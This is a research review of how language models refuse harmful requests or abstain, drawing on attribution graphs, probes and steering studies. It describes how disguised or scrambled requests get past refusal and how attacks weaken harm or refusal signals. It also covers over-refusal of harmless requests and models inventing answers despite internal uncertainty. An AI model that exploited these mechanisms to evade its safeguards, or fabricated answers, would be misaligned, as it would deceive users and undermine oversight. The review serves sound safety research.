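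One group of refusal features lowered the logit of "However", the first word of the refusal the model wrote. These features supported a blunter refusal beginning with "I". This example shows why it helps to say what an inhibitor inhibits.

The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero in two ways. When they kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns respond, the model carried on with the instructions. So besides supplying a suitable word, the sentence boundary seems to have changed what attention brought forward, and the refusal depended on that. To test this account, the researchers designed another variant of the request, which made the disguise somewhat more effective, as they had predicted.

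### What an attribution graph leaves out

The default graph contains only active features, so it can't show why the refusal features stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues call this a general shortcoming of their method.

In an invented example, a feature that represents making the weapon becomes active only if its inputs add up to more than 1. In the direct request, the weapon's name contributes 0.6 and the word "make" contributes 0.9, so the feature is active at 1.5. In the disguised request, the name still contributes 0.6, but "make" contributes nothing. The total is below the threshold, so the feature stays at zero, and the graph shows neither the feature nor the 0.6. A reader of the graph will find a reasonable account of the words the model wrote and no sign that anything is missing.

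Ameisen and colleagues point out that a researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand. But the researcher has to know which of tens of millions of features to add, and the method's main attraction is that it can find mechanisms nobody had thought of. The comparison run made the search manageable, because the researchers could look for features that were active in the direct request and weak or absent in the disguised one.

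Ameisen and colleagues also propose a search that wouldn't need a comparison run. A researcher would remove active features one at a time and list the inactive features that then become active. This should be good at finding suppressed signals. It would probably miss the signal in this case because, on the researchers' account, the signal wasn't suppressed but lacked an input, and removing other features wouldn't supply that input.

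These graphs do show some suppression. The features that suppressed "However" were visible because the researchers were tracing that output. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to image-generating models, also finds suppressors by their negative arrows to a competing concept. A suppressor that reduces a signal to zero is harder to find, because the default graph has no node for its arrow to point to.

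An even bigger problem for explaining this refusal is that the researchers compute each graph with the attention patterns fixed at their values from that run. The graph can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved or why other information did not. Adding the inactive features to the graph would not have confirmed the hypothesis that attention failed to connect the weapon with the request to make something.

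*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. Its method splits each attention score, which helps determine how much information moves from one token to another, into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. Some contributions are negative, so the method can help explain why the model did not attend to a token. Researchers still have to find the important negative contributions by hand. The paper's examples cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and simple true-or-false checks. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting the attention components of the same Claude model, but its case studies don't involve refusal either. The failure of attention in the late refusal remains a hypothesis with indirect support.

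Other researchers have the same difficulty with inactive features. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by five organisations, lists why a model did not behave differently among the questions that attribution graphs leave open. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still builds its graphs from active features, but it makes two graphs easier to compare. It traces both back from the same chosen output token, so a feature's share of the support for that token means the same thing in each graph.

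### A second comparison run

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes another request that the researchers had examined but left out of the paper. This request was for the same thing but less heavily disguised, and the model refused it immediately. The researchers had chosen it as a closer comparison for the disguised request that worked, because they expected the two to differ only slightly, in whatever caused the refusal.

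At first the graph looked familiar. After the model put together the weapon's name, features for the weapon activated features for harmful requests, which raised the logit of "I". But the researchers found no features specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" had very little influence. According to the original explanation, the model should therefore have been willing to answer.

The graph suggested that "make" had little influence, which implied that the model would still refuse if the user asked how to detect the weapon instead. The researchers checked this from the model's responses. It did refuse, and it opened with the same sentence as before, which wrongly implied that the user wanted to create the weapon. Under the heavier disguise, the model answered the detection question in full. It also answered when the user asked the question in plain words, but refused when the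 researchers lightly disguised the weapon's name. The lighter disguise was making refusals more likely, even for harmless questions.

The graph could explain the false implication. Once the model had begun to decline, it had to name something it would decline, and refusal features combined with features for the weapon to produce "creating". When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the model instead named detection, which the user had asked about. Grammar kept this mistaken refusal going, just as it had kept the earlier response going as an answer.

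The researchers could not establish what caused the refusal itself. One feature for the weapon promoted several of the harmful-request features, but it was more active on the plain question about detection, which the model answered, so it can't be the whole cause. When the researchers traced the other inputs back, they found mostly error nodes, which stand for activity that the dictionary of features fails to reproduce. Error nodes can't be interpreted and have no incoming arrows, so the tracing ends there. The researchers speculate that the model had learned in training to refuse text disguised in this way, but they found no feature for disguised text to support this.

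Disguised requests may be especially prone to this problem, because a dictionary is likely to do badly on text unlike anything in its training data. In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled request for harmful software, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Even the finding that no features for making the weapon were active depends on how the researchers labelled the features. Anthropic reports that some did seem to be about making the weapon, judging by their published example texts. But with more varied prompts, one of these was just as active on user names and code that merely contained the weapon's name.

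The follow-up shows that the lack of a clear signal for making the weapon does not guarantee an answer, because the model refused the lighter disguise without one. The model has at least one other route to refusal, and a complete explanation of the first response would also say why that route was inactive. The narrower claim survives, because adding the signal to the first run could still produce a refusal. But an auditor who compared the first run only with the lighter disguise would have found the signal missing from both, and might have rejected an explanation that the direct request supports.

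## Requests recognised as harmful and still answered

In the late refusal, the model started to answer because it had not yet recognised the harm. Models also answer some requests that their internal activity marks as harmful. In these cases, the failure occurs between recognising the harm and refusing.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these two kinds of failure call for different repairs. If a model no longer represents the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it represents the harm but doesn't use that representation, developers have to repair the link to refusal. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases with a probe, but the attempt failed and they withdrew it.

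### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Before a chat model reads a user's message, software wraps it in a fixed template. The template adds a few tokens after the request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, left these closing tokens out and found that three chat models refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. The requests were the same, so the closing tokens seemed to matter for refusing in particular.

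The researchers therefore compared the models' activity at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they averaged the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. This gave them two centres. They then scored other requests by

s = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, answered-harmless centre)

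Here h is the activity for the request, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If a request has a similarity of 0.8 to the first centre and 0.6 to the second, its score is 0.2, and it belongs with the refused harmful requests.

The two centres differ both in whether the requests were harmful and in whether the model refused them, so a score could reflect either. Harmful requests that the model answered can distinguish the two, because they should have positive scores if the score reflects harm and negative scores if it reflects refusal.

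At the end of the request, harmful requests that the models answered mostly had positive scores, while harmless requests that they refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options in financial trading, mostly had negative ones. At the end of the prompt, the signs were reversed. The activity seems to separate requests by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. The researchers also tested the tokens between these positions and the two just before the end of the request. Only the last token of the request separated requests by harm in all three models.

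These averages hide a good deal of variation. When Zhao and colleagues used the score at the end of the request as a classifier, it labelled 93.9% of the answered harmful requests as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. In the two newer models, over 40% of these failures look like cases where the model did not recognise the harm.

Some of those misses may be due to the classifier. The direction that marks harm varies with the kind of harm, so a centre built from one mix of requests can miss other kinds. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. On a separate set of harmful texts, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 classifiers caught at most 53% of any category.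 After the researchers added some examples from the category being tested, the classifiers caught at least 83%.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues also tried steering. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the request as a harm direction, and the difference between the refused and accepted centres at the end of the prompt as a refusal direction. Adding the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. (The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.)

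A refusal doesn't show whether the added direction changed the model's judgement of the request or only made the model more likely to decline. The "reply inversion" task is designed to separate these effects. It follows each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that judges the request harmful should then answer "Certainly", whereas a tendency to decline would still favour "No".

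| Request and normal reply | Intervention | Reply if the direction carries harm | Reply if it carries only refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, "No" | Add the direction | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | Subtract the direction | "No" | "Certainly" |

In Qwen2, steering with the harm direction tended to produce the replies in the third column, while steering with the refusal direction tended to produce those in the fourth. The researchers got similar results with differently worded questions and with Llama 3.

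The result for the harm direction is easier to interpret because the reply changed. For the refusal direction the reply stayed the same, which would also happen if the intervention did nothing. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing ones. At the closing tokens, the refusal direction could push the model directly towards "No" and hide a change in its judgement.

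The researchers rejected a version of the experiment that added the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens, because the direction had almost no effect on Qwen2's replies there. That version is arguably the better evidence, because it added both directions at the same tokens and only the harm direction changed the model's replies about the request.

### Newer models

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families, and extended their tests to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are closest around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. Someone who looked only at the middle layers could easily mistake them for a single direction.

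The same study looked at prompts written to get round a model's refusals. One kind weakened only the refusal signal, another weakened only the harm signal, and a third weakened both. An explanation of why one attack succeeded may therefore be wrong for another.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared refusing with a related decision, whether to morally approve or disapprove of something. He measured both at the token where the model settles on a reply. The directions for the two decisions had a cosine similarity of 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B, though the separation in Qwen was marginal. Moral judgement and refusal therefore seem at least partly separate in these models too.

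Low similarity between two directions is weaker evidence that they are unrelated when they come from different tokens, as Zhao's harm and refusal directions do. In all four models Reblitz-Richardson tested, activity at the token where the model selects its reply varies along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at the tokens of the request. Because of this difference, he explains, a direction taken from the request and one taken from the decision token will tend to have low similarity, whether or not one influences the other.

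### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which leaves more time for a refusal to be lost. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of these models. Five, including QwQ, Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 model, learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The other five were DeepSeek distillations, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, or safer versions of those distillations.

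The researchers trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusals from the model's last-layer activity at the final token before the answer. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the model's thinking and called its output the refusal score.

In the models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose as the model read and thought about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed marker that closes the thinking. The safer models showed little or no drop. When the thinking was cut short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

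Attention is the obvious suspect, because the closing marker is nearly the same in every run and has to get any information about the request from earlier tokens. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which bring in information separately. Yin and colleagues took what each head added to the residual stream at the drop and ran it through the probe alone:

contribution = W · Δh + b

W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and Δh is what the head added. A small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers then set the output of some of these heads to zero. Removing the heads selected with a 10% threshold more than doubled the refusal score, and a 3% threshold was enough to cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Without intervention, the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models gave harmful answers to 32.0% and 31.2% of the requests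 in one of the two benchmarks.

It isn't clear what the 3% is a share of. The abstract describes removing 3% "of these heads", meaning the suppressing ones. But the experiment uses 1%, 3% and 10% as thresholds for deciding which heads count as suppressing, and then removes all the heads that qualify. The Llama model has 1,024 heads, so 3% of them is about 31. If the suppressing heads were the top 10%, or about 102, 3% of those would be only three. The 3% is more likely a share of all the model's heads. According to the paper, removing many heads can make the model's output collapse, which is why it avoids the 10% threshold when generating text.

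The rise in the refusal score is weak evidence by itself. Yin and colleagues chose the heads for lowering the probe's output, so removing them should raise it. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence, but a damaged model that writes nonsense would also give fewer of them. The researchers count anything that isn't harmful as a refusal and report no comparison with removing the same number of random heads.

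*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found heads that attend strongly to an empty thinking section when the model reads a harmful request. Removing them lowered the refusal rate more than removing random heads did, and the most influential ones were in lower layers. So attention can help to maintain a refusal as well as undo it, and an auditor who finds a head that affects refusal has to check whether it makes refusal more or less likely.

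It is also unclear what Yin's probe measures. It was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so it could have learned to detect harm, refusal or both. At the final token it presumably detects more than harm, since the score drops there although the request is still harmful. But the probe was not trained on the thinking, and a high score there could mean only that the model is processing harmful content. What Yin and colleagues call an intention to refuse might therefore be recognition of harm that never led to a refusal.

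The labels are a smaller worry. Yin and colleagues found their refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that *Beyond a Single Direction* found less reliable for reasoning models. But the errors in such searches are mostly missed refusals, which would be left out of the probe's training data, so the probe may be worse at detecting refusals in unusual wording.

### How far the written reasoning fixes the outcome

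If the refusal signal disappears only at the end of the thinking, one might expect the outcome to stay open until then. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this in four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, without measuring any internal signal. For each of 2,446 prompts, the researchers had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each piece. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. This table gives the average standard deviation of those scores, a measure of how much the answers varied:

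| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The responses varied less once the reasoning was fixed, but the averages probably exaggerate the reasoning's effect. Each figure in the first column is based on up to 25 responses and each in the second on only five, and small samples tend to show less variation. If a model answered a prompt 5% of the time regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would still fall from about 0.18 with 25 responses to about 0.09 with five.

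The results for individual prompts are more convincing. For one question about fraud, the distilled Llama model produced five pieces of reasoning, and all ten continuations of each piece had the same score, which was 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the five pieces. Chance can't plausibly produce that pattern. The fall for GPT-OSS-20B is also too large for sample size to explain.

The researchers then looked for when the reasoning settles the outcome, using 32 prompts per model where the reasoning made a large difference. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled it. On the fraud question, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.98 when the reasoning began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do this, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In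 GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

Both openings name the same crime, so the harm was explicit in either case. In one, the model treats the question as a problem to solve, and in the other, as a request from a person. Perhaps only the second resembles the openings that led to refusals in the teacher's reasoning. The researchers suggest that distilled models copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. The models they compare differ in size as well as training, so they can't attribute the contrast to distillation alone.

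These results are compatible with a late drop in the refusal signal. The heads that Yin and colleagues found bring in information from earlier text, so the opening sentence could determine whether they later push against refusal, making the outcome predictable long before the signal drops. It is less clear why a model whose first sentence has already led it towards an answer would keep a strong intention to refuse until the last few tokens. That question would not arise if the probe was detecting harm during the thinking, rather than an intention to refuse. Running the probe on reasoning that reliably leads to an answer, and on reasoning about the same prompt that reliably leads to a refusal, would help to show which it was detecting.

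### Not passed on, suppressed or outcompeted

If a model represents the harm and still answers, there are three main possibilities:

| Explanation | Refusal signal | What should bring the refusal back |
|---|---|---|
| Not passed on | Does not form | Adding a refusal signal or repairing the link from harm |
| Suppressed | Forms, then something reduces it | Removing the suppressor |
| Outcompeted | Still strong at the output | Weakening the pull to answer |

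Zhao and colleagues' main finding was a harm signal at the end of the request and little refusal signal at the end of the prompt. This fits the first two explanations equally well, because the refusal score would be low whether the signal never formed or something cancelled it along the way. Zhao and colleagues didn't look for a suppressor. Chua and colleagues describe attacks as "suppressing" a direction, but they also measured weak activity along it, which doesn't show that anything suppressed the signal.

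Another of Zhao's experiments seems to show, at least partly, an outcompeted signal. The researchers trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores at the end of the request hardly changed, which on its own would suggest a broken link. However, the activity at the end of the prompt still differed between these requests and harmless ones, and adding the difference to harmless requests made the model refuse. Some of the refusal signal had evidently survived the training but was no longer enough to produce a refusal.

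Yin's study makes the best case for suppression because it reports a high probe score that suddenly falls, heads that contribute to the fall, and fewer harmful answers when those heads are removed. But if the probe was detecting harm before the fall, there may have been no refusal signal to suppress. The heads would then be blocking the step from detecting harm to refusing, and removing them would still reduce harmful answers. An auditor might reasonably describe this as either of the first two explanations.

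Competition is most plausible once a model has begun to answer. Chua and colleagues measured activity over the first 32 tokens of the answers that successful attacks produced. For two of the three kinds of attack, the harm signal and the refusal signal were both strong in these tokens, even where one had been weak in the prompt, but the model went on answering. Something similar happened in the late refusal, partway through the sentence of instructions. But Chua and colleagues found the harm direction for answer tokens by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so it may partly detect the harmful text itself.

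The multiple-choice experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues seems to involve more than one of these failures. They removed ten attention heads that support the answer letters in Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and their measure of refusal rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Refusal rose less in Qwen3 8B. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The heads are in layers 24 to 31, while the refusal direction is most prominent at layer 11, so removing them can't have strengthened the refusal signal there. It more likely weakened a competing signal near the output. But the refusal measure still reached only 0.05, and the refusal signal in this format had been close to its level for harmless questions. The weak refusal signal therefore probably explains most of the failure, and competition explains a small part.

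### Whether the model uses the harm signal

All of this assumes that the model uses the harm signals that researchers can read. A probe can learn to detect words about poison in a request even if nothing later in the network depends on what it detects. The model would then have "recognised" the harm only in the sense that the information was available.

Zhao's steering experiments partly answer this objection. Adding the harm direction changed what the models said about a request and often made Llama 3 refuse, so later computation can respond to a harm signal. The effect on refusals was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2, and the researchers suggest that a harm signal may not always be sufficient for refusal. Because they added the signal to harmless requests, the experiments also don't show whether the signal already present in an answered harmful request had any effect.

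In Yin's study, the objection applies to the high refusal score during thinking. Removing the heads affects the drop in that score at the end, but nobody removed the earlier signal to see whether refusals depended on it. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, which cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.7 for both main models. Their training also taught the models to write refusals to harmful requests, so not all of the improvement is evidence about the link. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* avoids this problem by changing the text the model continues from, but it doesn't establish what the model had recognised.

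Reblitz-Richardson asked most directly what refusal responds to. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers also release its earlier training stages, he identified a set of directions that carry moral content. In 42 pairs of matched requests, he then copied activity along some of these directions from one request to the other. Copying more directions shifted the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced.

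Refusal in this model depends on a harm signal, but not on most of the other moral information that a probe could read. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions. The dependence may vary between models. In a similar test, refusals in Llama 3.1 8B responded to moral content more broadly, and the Qwen result was unclear because there were so few pairs. GPT-OSS-20B responded to harm, but its own written reasoning could change whether it refused, in either direction.

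## Questions answered when the model should have abstained

Chat models sometimes make up a date, a title or a name when they should have abstained. The explanation for the best-studied failure to abstain starts from a signal that was present when it should have been absent. When a model answers a harmful request, by contrast, a natural explanation is that a signal against answering was missing or too weak.

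### Declining by default

The case comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that produced the late refusal. Lindsey and colleagues first ran it as a plain text predictor, without the formatting that marks a conversation. They gave it the start of a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an invented person, and it continued with pickleball. This is reasonable for a text predictor, because such sentences nearly always end with the name of a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

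In the attribution graph for the first token of the apology, features for sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features are active on texts in which the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the researchers infer that abstaining is the default in dialogue. "Unknown name" features also make abstaining more likely, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

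Something must therefore let the model answer when it does know. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and traced the graph back from the "can't answer" features. These features were either inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin. Features for Jordan had activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

The researchers tested this in both directions. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin run, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan run, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is weaker because it did not quite reproduce the abstention in the Batkin run, where the model wrote a full apology even though the user had also asked for a one-word answer.

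### A familiar name and an unknown answer

The researchers also asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

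| Question | "Known" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | Active | Inactive or weak | Basketball |
| A paper by Karpathy | Several weakly active | Inhibited | A paper he did not write |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features inactive | Active | Abstains |

The model chose that title because, once it had begun to answer, a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. It likely failed to abstain because Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, even though the model recognised the name without knowing the answer.

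Interventions support this account. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known" features in the Karpathy run, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually abstained. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batson run, the model made up an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention.

The researchers tested their explanation of the late refusal by adding a missing signal. The Karpathy run has an extra signal that the Batson run lacks, so the test here is to remove it. This difference also affects which repair to choose. Strengthening the "can't answer" features on every question would probably make the model decline questions it can answer, such as the one about Jordan. A more precise repair would make the "known answer" features depend on the answer and not just the name.

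Weak "known" features can be enough to make a model answer if it also has a good guess. In the toy formula for a model that declines by default, the chance of declining is sigmoid(5 − 3k − c), where k is the "known" signal and c is the pull to answer. With k at 1, half its strength in the released case, and c at 2, the model declines 50% of the time. If a famous title in the right field raises c to 4, it declines only 12% of the time. The model presumably had a better guess for Karpathy than for Batson, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of the familiar name. The intervention within the Karpathy run is better evidence of that effect because the question stayed the same.

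### Results that did not fit

To the researchers' surprise, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan run did not make the model abstain, so these features alone do not determine whether it abstains. This result may not contradict their account, because the features for Jordan would still have activated the "known" features, which would still have inhibited the "can't answer" features.

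The strength of the interventions is a bigger problem. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their activity on the original prompts, which suggested to them that part of the mechanism was missing. This matters particularly for the Karpathy example, because the "known" features were only weakly active and switching them off would remove only a weak signal. If the model abstained only after a much stronger push, other features were probably also helping to let it answer.

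The circuit extends an earlier finding in smaller models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by

s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

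and looked for features that scored well on all four kinds of entity. The best "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while its "known" counterpart responds to the correct names.

In the 2-billion-parameter chat model, adding the "unknown" feature made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model abstain much less often. Adding the "known" feature reduced abstention only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

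Unlike in Haiku, the "unknown" feature also made Gemma abstain about a well-known basketball player. The two models may work differently, but the size of the intervention may also explain the result. Ferrando and colleagues added a direction about twice as large as the model's entire residual stream at those layers. Removing the direction from the weights is better evidence of how the model normally abstains, because it only takes away a signal the model was using.

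In Gemma, the "unknown" feature also reduced the attention of heads that normally fetch facts about an entity. An unfamiliar name can therefore make the model less able to answer correctly, as well as more likely to abstain.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A check for familiar names is little help when a question has no answer. In a forum post's test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 1,031 of the 3,369 questions were unanswerable because they were hypothetical, contradictory, matters of opinion or about the future. A probe on the model's activity at the end of the prompt distinguished these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds, so guessing scores 50%). But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

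In the post's counts, the model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4%. It abstained often, but at almost the same rate whether or not a question had an answer. Many of the answerable questions were trivia, so the model may have been right to abstain on those it lacked the answer to. That would fit a circuit that responds to unfamiliar names and topics. Ferrando and colleagues found "known" and "unknown" features in Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody has checked whether those features account for these abstentions.

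The probe's accuracy may be inflated. The answerable questions came from existing benchmarks and the unanswerable ones from another source, so it could have learned differences in style. A small model also judged whether each response was an abstention, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels by hand.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, avoid the first problem with matched pairs of prompts, in which one prompt has an answer and the other breaks a formal rule. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but models sometimes reply that it is 0. In Python, calling a text function on the number 1 to check whether it starts with "1" causes an error, but models sometimes reply "True".

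Du and Hu looked for a direction that separates impossible prompts from answerable ones. They first removed the 100 main ways in which answerable prompts differ from one another, such as topic and format, and then took the average difference between impossible and answerable prompts in what was left. Before the models had written anything, this one direction separated the two groups on new prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

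The impossibility direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Du and Hu argue that the models recognise impossibility but that this signal does not reach the mechanism for declining. A model can also recognise harm without refusing, although in that case it at least has a trained refusal mechanism that the signal could reach.

The low similarity only weakly supports this argument, because a model does not obviously need its refusal mechanism to point out that a cotangent is undefined. When the models did point out the problem, they almost never used standard refusal language. Du and Hu therefore also looked for a direction that separates impossible prompts where the model pointed out the problem from those it answered. The average similarity between this direction and the impossibility direction was 0.40.

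That figure complicates their conclusion, because a positive similarity implies that the prompts the models answered were, on average, less far along the impossibility direction than those where they pointed out the problem. Weaker recognition could explain some of the failures. The forum post found the reverse in Llama, where the unanswerable questions it answered scored as slightly more unanswerable than those it declined. The post's unanswerable questions were far more varied, though, so the score may partly reflect the kind of question.

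Steering shows that the impossibility signal can affect behaviour. In Mistral 7B, adding the direction to answerable prompts made the model treat them as invalid. The share of replies that changed was higher than with a random direction, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code. Subtracting the direction from prompts the model had correctly identified as impossible made it answer them, with changes 38 and 44 points above random, respectively. Results in the other three models were less consistent. In Qwen3 14B, steering worked well in code but failed in mathematics, whether the direction was added or subtracted. Several models also began to produce broken text at higher steering strengths.

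These experiments leave out the most relevant case, an impossible question that the model answered when it should have abstained. If the signal is present there but has too little influence, strengthening it should make the model point out that the question is impossible. Du and Hu ran a rougher test across 16 models of whether steering reduces made-up answers, but they treat it only as supporting evidence. Since the direction can clearly affect behaviour in models such as Mistral, the failure may be better described as a weak connection than a missing one.

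### How much confidence is enough

Many questions have an answer, and the model has some idea of it. Whether to abstain then depends on how confident the model is and how much confidence it requires. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two factors in a four-phase experiment.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option, after a correction that made it match the model's accuracy more closely, as a measure of confidence. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option for abstaining. The abstention rate roughly followed

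P(abstain) = sigmoid((T − C) / τ)

where C is confidence from the first phase, T is the threshold at which the model abstains half the time, and τ is how gradually it switches. The fitted threshold was about 77% and τ about 20 points. A model with these values abstains 73% of the time when its confidence is 57%, and 27% of the time when its confidence is 97%. The 77% is not a fixed property of GPT-4o, because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and urged the model to play safe.

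A model can therefore fail to abstain because C is too high or because T is too low. Karpathy's case resembles the first, since a familiar name made the model act as though it knew the answer. A model that correctly represents a 40% chance of being right and answers anyway would be an example of the second.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, the availability of relevant text or the question's wording. But GPT-4o still made poor use of its confidence, which carried much of the information needed to abstain well. The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had abstained on the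 56.6% of questions where it was least confident, over 90% of its remaining answers would probably have been right, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions of confidence.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting the difference between its activity on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The steering was at most about 6% the size of the residual stream, far smaller than in the Gemma 2 experiments.

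However, the direction may represent more than confidence. The researchers sorted questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so the direction could partly represent a tendency to choose the abstain option. Changing that tendency would naturally change abstention. Their finding that confidence accounts for 67.1% of the steering effect is also hard to interpret, because their measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of the abstain option.

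In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models what confidence threshold to use. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it abstained much more than instructed. When its confidence was 80% and it was told to abstain below about 46%, it still abstained half the time. Gemma hardly responded to the same instruction until the threshold was very high, and the researchers had to reword it. If an instruction to abstain when unsure has no effect, the model may have a poor estimate of its confidence, or the instruction may not have changed its threshold.

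### Training to reason and training to answer

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered definitively. One question was how much medicine to give a dog, given the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained an average of 24% less than the ordinary chat models they were made from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on questions that did have answers. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving one of them more tokens to think with improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

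In many cases the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A failure to represent uncertainty is therefore unlikely to explain these answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewarded definite answers.

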